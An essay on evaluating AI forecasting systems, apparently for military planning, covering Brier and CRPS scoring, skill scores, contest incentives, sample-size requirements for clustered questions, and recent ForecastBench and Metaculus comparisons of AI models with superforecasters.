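For a question with several possible answers, Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for all of them. This works well when the answers have no order, such as which pass an enemy will attack, but less well for quantities. Suppose the true number of deaths in a month falls between 200 and 399. One forecaster gave that range 40% and put the other 60% on 100 to 199. Another gave it 40% and put 60% on fewer than 100. Both score 0.72, although the first forecast was closer.

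The continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to work by James Matheson and Robert Winkler in 1976, gives credit for being close:

$$
\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(y)-\mathbf{1}\{y\ge x\}\bigr)^2\,dy.
$$

Here $x$ is the true amount, $F(y)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to an amount of $y$ or less, and $\mathbf{1}\{y\ge x\}$ is 1 when $y$ is at least $x$ and 0 otherwise. The formula is in effect the sum, over every possible $y$, of the Brier scores for the forecaster's answers to "Will the amount be $y$ or less?"

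The penalty is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. If ships unload 4,000 tonnes of supplies at the besieged port, a strategist that forecast exactly 5,000 gets a penalty of 1,000 tonnes. One that gave even chances to 4,000 and 6,000 gets a penalty of 500 tonnes. A penalty in tonnes cannot be averaged with a penalty for a yes-or-no question, so the army would need to keep separate records or first compare each score with a baseline.

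### Splitting the score into its parts

A commander who sees an average Brier score of 0.17 doesn't know whether the system's probabilities are too high, whether it can tell dangerous weeks from safe ones, or whether the questions were hard. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, so that $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts gave the probability $f_k$, and let $\bar o_k$ be the share of those events that happened and $\bar o$ the share that happened overall. Then the average Brier score is

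$$
\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}
-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}
+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.
$$

The uncertainty term depends only on the events. It is largest, at 0.25, when half of them happen. Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions and 30 of the events happen, so that the uncertainty is 0.21:

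| System | Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60 | 6 (10%) | 0 | 0.024 |
| A | 80% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| B | 30% | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0 | 0 |

System A scores 0.016 − 0.060 + 0.21 = 0.166, and System B scores 0.21. B is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing where to send a reserve brigade, because it gives every question the same probability. A is overconfident when it forecasts 80%, but its staff can learn to read 80% as 60%, which would improve the score to 0.15. They can't correct poor discrimination this way. Similarly, in a series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that rain came more often when forecasters gave it a higher probability, but the probabilities didn't match how often it rained. He recommended adjusting the scale.

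Murphy's method suits repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that it is harder to apply to tournaments with many topics and time spans. Suppose half of an army's questions are about coups, which happen 2% of the time, and half are about shelling on an active front, which happens 98% of the time. A system that reported only those two frequencies would have a discrimination of 0.23 out of a possible 0.25, yet it could not tell a month with a likely coup from any other month. The army would learn more by applying Murphy's method to each kind of event separately.

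### When systems answer different questions

Raw scores also mislead when two systems answer different questions. On the quiet border, a system with no skill can report the historical 2% every month and score about 0.02. System A has skill but scores 0.166, which is more than eight times as high, and higher is worse. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of forecasting situations. Weather forecasters have the same problem, since some places and seasons are easier to predict than others.

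Meteorologists respond with a skill score, which measures improvement over a baseline. For the Brier score it is

$$
1-\frac{\text{forecaster's average score}}{\text{baseline's average score}}.
$$

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, and one that only matches the baseline gets 0. If the baseline for System A's questions is the 30% frequency, System A's skill score is 1 − 0.166/0.21, or about 0.21. On the quiet border, a system that only repeats the historical frequency gets 0.

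Dividing by the baseline's score generally produces a score that is not proper, because the baseline's score depends on how the events turn out, and so the division changes how much the forecaster's penalties count in each case. Murphy showed that the benefit of misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting the baseline's score avoids the problem altogether, because the forecaster's reports can't change the amount subtracted.

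ForecastBench subtracts each question's estimated difficulty from a forecaster's score so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the benchmark's original superforecasters and its latest AI models had no questions in common. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the difficulty of a question from a prediction market or forecasting site is the Brier score of the market's forecast. For questions from a dataset such as ACLED's, a statistical model treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's effect and a question's effect. Two forecasters with no shared questions can then be compared through others whose questions overlap with theirs, much as two chess players who have never met can be compared through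 shared opponents.

The adjustment seems to help. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post about ForecastBench's market questions, reports that in the institute's simulations, adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true accuracy, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. But Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison with humans relies on forecasts from July 2024 and grows less reliable every month.

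The published numbers can also change when nobody's forecasts have. On the 57 market questions that had settled, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so their adjusted score was about −0.017 (negative means better than the market). Dominus found that this adjusted score stayed the same between April and August 2026 while their published Brier Index fell from 80.3 to 75.6. The index includes the average difficulty of all the benchmark's market questions, and newer questions had raised that average. A commander who saw only the index might think the forecasters were getting worse.

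### Copying the market price

A system might get a good adjusted score while using little judgement of its own. For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. An entrant that submits this price will do well, because the price already reflects the work of many traders. Copying was even safer under the benchmark's first scoring rules, because Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unsettled market questions by their distance from the latest crowd forecast.

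Dominus tested how many entrants did better than the market, using data up to 11 August 2026 on 527 entrants with at least 50 settled market questions each. For every question, Dominus subtracted the market's Brier score from the entrant's, then redrew each entrant's questions at random 2,000 times to see how much its average might vary by luck. Some of the 527 entrants would look unusually good or bad by chance, so Dominus also applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entrants did worse than the market and none did better. The two closest to beating it were an AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast.

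The 442 did worse than the market's price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes this as the price they were shown. The later price was ten days more recent than the one in the prompt and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so some entrants may have lost to it and still matched the price they saw. It is also unclear whether the 527 include ForecastBench's own runs without a price in the prompt, which would lose easily. Redrawing questions one at a time treats them as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are if many concern the same election or war.

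The post also gives a count that is closer to the headline claim. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 (75%) had a Brier Index no higher than Dominus's estimate for a forecaster that simply submitted the price it was shown. This count doesn't allow for luck, but it also supports the broad conclusion that most entrants would have done at least as well by copying the price.

In ForecastBench's paired runs, its own baseline models had a median Brier Index of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Answering 50% every time would have scored 50, and copying the price would have scored about 70.9. The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have responded publicly to the post, but it did explain its scoring to Dominus, who acknowledges that it had already disclosed every effect involved.

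Using a market price is sensible if the aim is accuracy. Bastani and colleagues report that Cassi's system compares its forecast with the price and lets a language model reconsider when the two differ widely, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. But a strategist should be judged on what it adds to the information an army already has. Subtracting the price's Brier score from each system's score doesn't measure this by itself. If all the systems face the same questions, the subtraction changes every score by the same amount, so the system that copies the price best keeps its place in the ranking.

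Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, runs a different test on ForecastBench data. It predicts outcomes from the market price alone, then adds the AI system's forecast and measures how much the predictions improve under the logarithmic score. A system with a worse Brier score than the market could still pass if its forecasts contained information missing from the price. The average improvement from AI models was about 0.001, close to zero, and did not grow between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters' forecasts improved the predictions by about 0.09, though on only one round of questions. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its authors develop forecasting systems.

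An army would seldom have a market price for its secret questions, but it would have its own staff's estimates. A strategist that saw them could copy them just as easily. The simplest precaution is to record the strategist's forecast before showing it the staff's estimate. The army could then run the same test to find out whether the strategist's forecasts contained information that the staff's estimates lacked.

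### Why contests reward exaggeration

These arguments for honest reporting assume that forecasters want the best possible score. In a contest they want to finish first, which changes what they should report. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event. One believes the chance is 80% and the other 90%, and the better Brier score wins. If both are honest, the forecaster at 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% while the other still reports 90%, her expected Brier score gets worse, but she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

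People do this in real contests. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict US college basketball games on the machine-learning contest site Kaggle. He told Kaggle afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. The same thing can happen with AI strategists, even if the systems themselves don't want a prize. If an army gives a contract to whichever company's system tops a leaderboard, each company has a reason to make its system's forecasts bolder before submitting them. A company with several entries can make some bolder and others more cautious, and hope that one wins by luck.

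Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasters have better odds. With two forecasters whose Brier scores are $B_1$ and $B_2$, the first wins with probability

$$
\tfrac12+\tfrac12(B_2-B_1).
$$

Every 0.01 added to her own Brier score now lowers her chance of winning by half a percentage point. She therefore wants the lowest expected Brier score, and by the earlier proof of properness she gets it by reporting what she believes. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

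The weakness of this lottery is that skill has little effect on who wins. With ten companies entered, even a perfect forecaster could have at most a 20% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to the company that wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the best forecaster almost always wins the prize. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best choice only if forecasters regard the events as unrelated, and questions about one war are plainly related.

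In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) know of no important competition that has used these lotteries, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random. They propose scoring each forecaster against a combined forecast from its most accurate rivals, since a single yes-or-no outcome is a noisy guide to the right probability. On past tournament data, these scores predicted forecasters' later accuracy better than ordinary scores did. The method would poorly suit a strategist valued for seeing what everyone else had missed, because a lone correct warning would count as an error if the best rivals had all expected peace.

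An army could avoid a contest by paying every company a fixed fee minus an amount proportional to its system's average Brier score. Each company would then earn the most, on average, by submitting honest forecasts, unless it expected first place to bring a much larger contract later.

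## How many forecasts are needed, and how much faster they come than campaigns

Even under a proper scoring rule, a good score is partly luck, so a commander has to wait until an AI strategist has made enough forecasts to distinguish skill from luck. The wait depends more on how many separate wars and crises the army can ask about than on how many questions it can write.

### Testing campaigns and testing forecasts

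Suppose an army wants to tell a strategist that wins 70% of its campaigns from one that wins 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of approving the 50% winner and wants at least an 80% chance of approving the 70% winner (a one-sided 5% test with 80% power). The army would need about 37 campaigns and would approve the strategist if it won at least 24 of them. Telling a 60% winner from a 50% winner by the same standard would take about 153 campaigns. These figures assume that all the campaigns are equally hard and that the result of one doesn't affect the next, although an army that has just lost a campaign usually starts the next one in a worse position.

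To test forecasts, the army subtracts the strategist's Brier score from the baseline's on each question. Suppose the baseline gives an attack a 60% chance, the strategist gives it 70%, and the true chance is 70%. If the attack happens, the strategist beats the baseline by 0.07. If it doesn't, the strategist loses by 0.13. On average the strategist gains 0.01 per question, but the standard deviation (the typical spread around that average) is about 0.09, roughly nine times the average gain, so the result of a single question depends much more on luck than on skill.

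The army can calculate how many independent questions it needs from

$$
n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\,s}{a}\right)^2 .
$$

Here $a$ is the strategist's true average advantage over the baseline and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences between their scores. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. For an advantage of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the formula gives about 348 questions.

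*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a design for a public contest between AI forecasters, gets the figure of 0.15 by assuming that forecaster and baseline differ by about 15 percentage points on events with even odds. On the same assumption, detecting an advantage of 0.05 would take only 56 questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 would take 1,392. The last figure may be too high, because it assumes a strategist whose forecasts differ from the baseline by 15 points but are only slightly more accurate. A strategist that differed by only ten points, and whose probabilities were right on average, would also have an advantage of 0.01. Luck would affect its score relative to the baseline less, because the differences are smaller, so 618 questions would be enough.

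Published results suggest that a standard deviation of 0.15 is realistic but towards the high end. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater with superforecasters, market prices and another AI model on questions from ForecastBench. If the paper's significance tests were one-sided, its results imply standard deviations between about 0.07 and 0.17. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 would then take between about 76 and 447 questions.

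A forecaster's advantage depends on the baseline it is measured against. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect even good forecasters to beat a busy prediction market by only 0.01 to 0.03. A historical frequency is usually easier to beat, so an army that used one as the baseline could finish its test sooner. But the army would learn only that the strategist is better than a very simple rule.

The campaign test detects whether a strategist wins more than half the time, while the forecasting test detects whether its probabilities are more accurate than a baseline's. A strategist could pass the forecasting test and still plan badly. It is also not known how a gain of 20 percentage points in win rate compares with an improvement of 0.02 in Brier score, so it means little that one test takes about nine times as many observations as the other. An army can only compare how long each kind of record takes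 to build.

Over a short record, a worse forecaster can outscore a better one by luck. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a hypothetical forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with a rival whose forecasts are always ten percentage points off. When the events have even odds, the rival has about a 16% chance of the better score after 100 questions, and about 2% after 400. MacKay himself won his university department's contest to predict the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. His average score was 0.002 better than that of the runner-up, who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

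### Many questions about one war

All these numbers assume that every question is independent, which the ten questions about the besieged port were not. To allow for this, survey statisticians multiply the required number of questions by

$$
1+(m-1)r,
$$

where $m$ is the number of questions in each question cluster and $r$ is the correlation between them. Here $r$ has to measure how closely the strategist's advantage over the baseline on one question goes with its advantage on another question about the same crisis. If a surprise hurts the strategist and the baseline equally, it disappears when the army subtracts one score from the other, so $r$ may be lower than the correlation between the strategist's raw errors.

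With ten questions per crisis and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7. The army would then need about 1,290 questions, spread over about 129 crises, instead of 348 independent ones.

Asking more questions about each crisis soon stops helping. The effective sample size of $m$ questions about one crisis is

$$
\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r},
$$

which always stays below $1/r$. If the correlation is 0.3, ten questions about a crisis provide as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, a hundred provide as much as 3.26, and no number can provide more than 3.33. The army would therefore need at least 104 crises even if it could ask unlimited questions about each.

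The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same quantity in two tests of AI systems that have nothing to do with forecasting. For school mathematics problems generated from the same template, the correlation was 0.74. For software repairs in the same code repository, it was 0.037. With those values, the approximate number of crises needed to detect an advantage of 0.02 would be:

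| Questions per crisis | Correlation 0.037 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 348 | 348 | 348 |
| 10 | 46 | 129 | 267 |
| 50 | 20 | 109 | 259 |
| Unlimited | 13 | 104 | 258 |

Questions about a war could resemble either test. Whether a town will fall by 1 March and whether it will fall by 8 March are almost the same question, like two mathematics problems from one template. Whether a neutral state will close its ports may have much less in common with them. A question writer can therefore build a track record faster by choosing questions so that no single surprise would decide them all.

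An army could estimate the correlation from AI systems it has already scored. For the software test, Qiu used the results of ten earlier systems to predict how much a typical new system's results would vary, and using three worked nearly as well. The army would need records from many crises, because it can't measure how much results differ between wars using only one war.

Qiu's results show that margins of error can mislead when a test's questions come from few sources. When 100 mathematics problems came from only ten templates, the usual 95% margins of error included the true score 51% of the time. A standard correction, which redraws whole templates at random to see how much the score changes, raised this to 85%. When all 40 software tasks came from a single repository, the same kind of correction never worked, because there was no second repository to draw. Similarly, a strategist with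 a thousand scored forecasts about one war could have a narrow margin of error that bore little relation to how it would do in the next war.

The number of questions in a published test can overstate the number of independent outcomes. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 prediction-market questions, but these came from only 322 markets, each used at five different dates. Questions from the same market share one outcome, so the test contained at most 322 independent outcomes, and fewer if several markets concerned the same tariff dispute or election.

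Separate crises can also be related. A new government in Washington might stop sending weapons to several allies in the same month, and a strategist that guessed this correctly would score well on all of those wars. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a score from a single period may depend on a few correct guesses, and recommends testing over several separate periods. An army that collected all 129 crises in one year would probably have less evidence than the formula implies.

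### Converting questions into years

The Correlates of War project, a standard academic dataset, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, or about one every two years. An AI strategist that planned one campaign in every such war would take about 75 years to complete 37 campaigns, and it would take longer in practice because no strategist would be invited to take part in every war. A long war can include several campaigns, which would shorten the wait, but their results would be correlated, like the answers to questions about one crisis.

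The International Crisis Behavior project has recorded about five international crises a year since 1918. Active conflicts are more numerous because most last for years and involve a government fighting rebels. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 state-based conflicts in 2024, 11 of them large enough to meet its definition of war.

The forecasting site Metaculus gives an idea of how many questions people can write. Its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems had 327 questions in 14 weeks, or about 23 a week, on subjects from car sales to elections. ForecastBench uses templates to produce about 500 a week. The table shows estimates, based on these rates and counts, of how long an army would take to detect an advantage of 0.02, excluding the wait for the last questions to settle.

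| What the army asks about | How related the questions are | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated events, 23 questions a week | Independent | 15 weeks |
| Every new international crisis, ten questions each | Correlation of 0.3 within a crisis | About 26 years |
| All 61 conflicts, ten questions each per quarter | Correlation of 0.3 within a quarter, none between quarters | Just over six months |
| All 61 conflicts, ten questions each per year | Correlation of 0.3 within a year, none between years | Just over two years |
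| All 61 conflicts, any number of questions | Correlation of 0.3 for as long as the conflict lasts | Never, unless new conflicts begin |

The last row follows from the ceiling. If questions about the same conflict stayed correlated at 0.3 however far apart in time they were, all 61 conflicts together could provide no more evidence than about 203 independent questions. That assumption is too pessimistic, because a surprise in a war's first month has little bearing on a question asked three years later. Treating each quarter as independent is probably too optimistic, because an army's collapse affects the fighting for more than three months. One or two years seems a reasonable guess for the wait, and that is still dozens of times shorter than 75 years.

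That speed comes from counting conflicts that may be very unlike the war the army is preparing for. If the army counted only the 11 wars, and treated each as a new cluster once a year, it would wait nearly 12 years. It could loosen the criteria slightly, for example by adding crises between states that stopped short of war, but any change that shortened the wait would also make the record less relevant.

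### What existing tournaments can tell apart

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a new AI system appears on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard once 225 of its dataset questions have settled, typically about ten days after it submits its forecasts. It joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. If the 225 questions were independent and the standard deviation were 0.15, they would be enough to detect an advantage of about 0.025.

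The institute says its analysis suggests the early rankings are robust. But a ranking based on questions that settle within ten days measures very short-range forecasting, and many of those questions will depend on the same week's news. Even on the main leaderboard, the institute could not statistically distinguish several leading AI systems from the superforecasters.

Metaculus's tournament lasted longer but still couldn't reliably rank the leading AI systems. Of its 327 questions, 297 counted towards the scores. The top ten systems had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, where a higher score means greater accuracy relative to the other entrants. Their 95% margins of error were about 8.5 points wide on average, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the ten. Metaculus gave some questions less weight because their outcomes might be related. When it removed those weights,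 the same ten systems stayed on top, although the eighth and tenth changed places.

On 99 of the questions, Metaculus also compared a combined forecast from ten AI systems with one from ten professional forecasters, using a form of the logarithmic score. The professionals did better by 1.25 points, with a margin of error from 4.87 points in their favour to 2.37 points in favour of the AI systems. With a margin that wide, 99 questions are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 4.5 points, but detecting a true gap of 1.25 would take about 1,300. In the second quarter of 2025, 93 questions were enough to establish that the professionals were ahead, because the gap was about 20 points.

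In August 2025, Alur and colleagues had the AIA Forecaster predict events in prediction markets that were still open, so that it could not find the answers online. On the 64 markets that had closed by the end of the test, its average Brier score was 0.100, against 0.111 for the market price, but the researchers say they could not distinguish the two statistically. If the difference between the two scores on each question had a standard deviation of 0.15, it would take nearly 1,200 independent questions to detect an average advantage of that size.

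Small tests can therefore detect large differences, but the leading AI systems no longer differ much from one another or from a good baseline. An army could reject a bad strategist within weeks, but choosing between two good ones could take years.

The choice becomes harder when many companies compete. If 20 strategists with no real advantage each had a 5% chance of passing, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The army could bring that back to about 5% by using a test that each of them had only a 0.25% chance of passing, which would raise the number of independent questions from 348 to about 749. Checking the scores every week and stopping as soon as a favourite passed would also make it more likely that a strategist with no real advantage passed, so the army should fix the number of questions in advance.

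AI systems add another source of luck, because the same system may give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Alur and colleagues found that single forecasts varied so much that the average score was unstable even over 1,610 questions. Averaging ten forecasts for each question reduced the variation and made the system more accurate. An army should record how many times it asked each question, since a strategist that earned its record by averaging ten forecasts might do worse in a crisis with time for only one.

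### Whether skill lasts from one year to the next

A record that takes a year or two to build is useful only if the skill lasts. Among people it largely does. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who did very well one year mostly continued to do well the next. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report a correlation of about 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next, with roughly 30% of superforecasters dropping out of the top 2% each year. Some of that turnover was luck, because a forecaster near the cut-off can drop below it without getting any worse.

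An AI strategist's skill may also decline because its training ends on a fixed date, and without new information it gradually falls behind events. When Alur and colleagues switched off their system's access to search, its Brier score on the 64 closed markets rose from 0.100 to 0.361, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. A military system that lost its news feeds in a war might forecast far worse than its peacetime record suggests, even if the model had not changed.

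Because records take so long to build, researchers have looked for shortcuts. Some have developed short proficiency tests for people, with reasoning puzzles and a few forecasting tasks, and the results correlate with later accuracy. There is less reason to expect skill at puzzles to indicate forecasting skill in AI systems, because developers can train them on puzzles directly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that AI models could already solve most problems on a qualifying exam for the United States' mathematical olympiad. Metaculus's professional forecasters were still well ahead of the best AI forecasters that year.

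Another shortcut is to score forecasts before the events happen, by measuring how far they are from a market price. Alur and colleagues did this for 1,750 forecasts on markets that had not yet closed, which gave them far more data than the 64 that had closed. This was a sensible way to show that search helped, because a system that is far from a good market price is usually wrong. But a system that copies the price gets the best possible score, so the method is a poor way to find an exceptional strategist.

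An AI strategist could also answer thousands of questions about simulated wars and be scored immediately, but the value of its record would then depend on how closely the simulations resembled real wars.

### When the model is replaced

Suppose a developer replaces a model after six months, and the model's questions take 38 days to settle, the average delay in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. Only forecasts from about the first 21 weeks would settle in time, or about 480 forecasts at Metaculus's pace of 23 questions a week. With ten questions per crisis and a correlation of 0.3, they would provide as much evidence as 130 independent forecasts, enough to detect an advantage of about 0.033. The developer would probably replace a strategist with an advantage of 0.02 before anyone could show that it was better than the baseline.

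A forecasting score often covers several versions of an AI system. Metaculus let entrants change their AI models and instructions during the season, so an entrant's average may combine results from more than one version. This is fair in a contest between developers, but an army would not know which version earned a good score.

An army cannot assume that an upgrade has kept the old system's skill, and even a change of settings can matter. Metaculus ran eight pairs of its own AI forecasters that differed only in how much they reasoned before answering, and the one that reasoned more did better in every pair. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 with less. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.2, with the same instructions and more reasoning, scored 8.6, although its margin of error overlapped with GPT-5.1's.

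The army could, however, test the upgrade without starting again. MacKay shows that luck affects a comparison less when the two forecasters agree more closely. If the old and new versions' forecasts typically differ by five percentage points, the standard deviation of the differences in their scores is at most about 0.05. If the versions are equally skilled, about 39 independent questions would give the army an 80% chance of ruling out, at the 5% level, that the new one is worse by 0.02. Correcting for clusters raises this to about 143. The army would have to run both versions on the same questions for several weeks before retiring the old one. It should also compare new versions with the original baseline now and then, because losses too small to detect at each upgrade could add up to a large one.

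Testing the new version on old questions would be quicker, but its training data may include the answers, and a search tool may find them even when set to exclude anything published after a certain date. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their system's search results revealed later information, which had little effect on its overall score. Another model they tried seemed to forecast extremely well, but they found that about 17% of its searches had revealed something about the event in question, affecting 57% of the test. On a military network, an army could hold back reports from after the date of each question, but it would also have to be sure that the model's training data didn't include the events.

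Long-range questions make the problem worse. Planning a campaign involves judging whether an ally will still be fighting in a year and whether the enemy can replace its losses over two winters. If a model is used for only six months, none of its forecasts on such questions will be scored in that time, so a commander will have a record made up almost entirely of forecasts about the next few weeks.

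Settling long-range questions as soon as possible can also distort the record. A question about whether a government will fall by the end of the year can be settled as yes on any day, but as no only on 31 December. In June, the settled questions would therefore include only governments that had already fallen, and a strategist that predicted collapse everywhere would score very well until the year ended. The army can prevent this by leaving every question out of the average until its deadline has passed, even if the answer is already known, but it will then wait longer for the record.

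## How accurately AI systems forecast today, in general and on armed conflict

The best AI systems now forecast ordinary political and economic events about as well as the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence about how well they forecast war. Most of it concerns monthly counts of violence, which a simple rule can often forecast well, and very little concerns invasions or enemy plans.

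### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench's dataset questions are based on data such as ACLED conflict records and share prices. Its market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and more often concern one-off events that call for judgement.

In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model. Extending the trend, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The leading system was from Cassi, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind.

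The institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a p-value of 0.14 is also quite compatible with a small real gap. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

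Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had reported a clear human lead on these questions, 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. By August, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Dominus calculates that Cassi's system beat the market's Brier score by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, a difference much too small to establish who is better.

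The AI lead looks wider on dataset questions. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only these questions. The institute says AI models may have an advantage here because these questions mostly require looking up data and working out how often similar things have happened.

All these comparisons use forecasts that 39 superforecasters made once, on 21 July 2024. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it by early October.

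### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts are old, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The Good Judgment Project's experiments had already shown that teams forecast better than individuals. On this view, ForecastBench leaves out much of what makes superforecasters accurate.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October announcement made the opposite complaint, that the human side of the comparison is too strong. The benchmark compares a single AI system with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. Both complaints are reasonable, because the median is stronger than one superforecaster and probably weaker than a team that discusses and updates its forecasts.

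Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgement about new situations. The institute's examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can approach these questions with sports and climate data. Some entrants may also just be following the market price.

Dominus's analysis answers part of this. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. The mix of questions doesn't seem to have favoured the AI systems either. When Dominus adjusted the superforecasters' results for how uncertain the market had been about their questions, their margin over the market rose only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. That adjustment can't correct for two years of change in the world or for the lack of teamwork.

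Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market gave it a little over 90% and the AI at one point less than 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but a 90% forecast that comes true has a Brier score of only 0.01, where 0 is perfect. The Federal Reserve also meets only eight times a year, so the test can have covered only about 14 decisions and is weak evidence that superforecasters are better.

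The most important objection for an AI strategist concerns subject matter. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch expects machines to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions are stable, but he counts geopolitics and strategic risk among the hard cases. He says nobody has yet had AI systems and superforecasters answer the same questions on these subjects at the same time. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, but he also invites the AI companies to a contest that could prove him wrong.

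### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions. Its spring 2026 contest set ten professional forecasters against a team of ten bots (automated AI forecasters) on 99 questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the organisers chose the bots by their results on other questions, so that no bot could get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. They also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

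A question's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. The last column below uses this formula to convert the average score into the bots' typical probability for the true answer when the professionals gave it 50%.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Bots' probability where professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
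| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |

The bots showed no improvement over the first four seasons, then closed most of the gap with the professional forecasters. The professionals' remaining lead is small enough that it could be luck. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

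The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while each bot had an hour and a half. But the bots forecast at the end of those three days, so they may have seen later news. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. Metaculus found that the bot team did better than the professionals on questions about quantities and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Only nine of the 99 questions were multiple choice, however, so the finding is weak evidence about multiple-choice questions such as which pass an enemy will attack.

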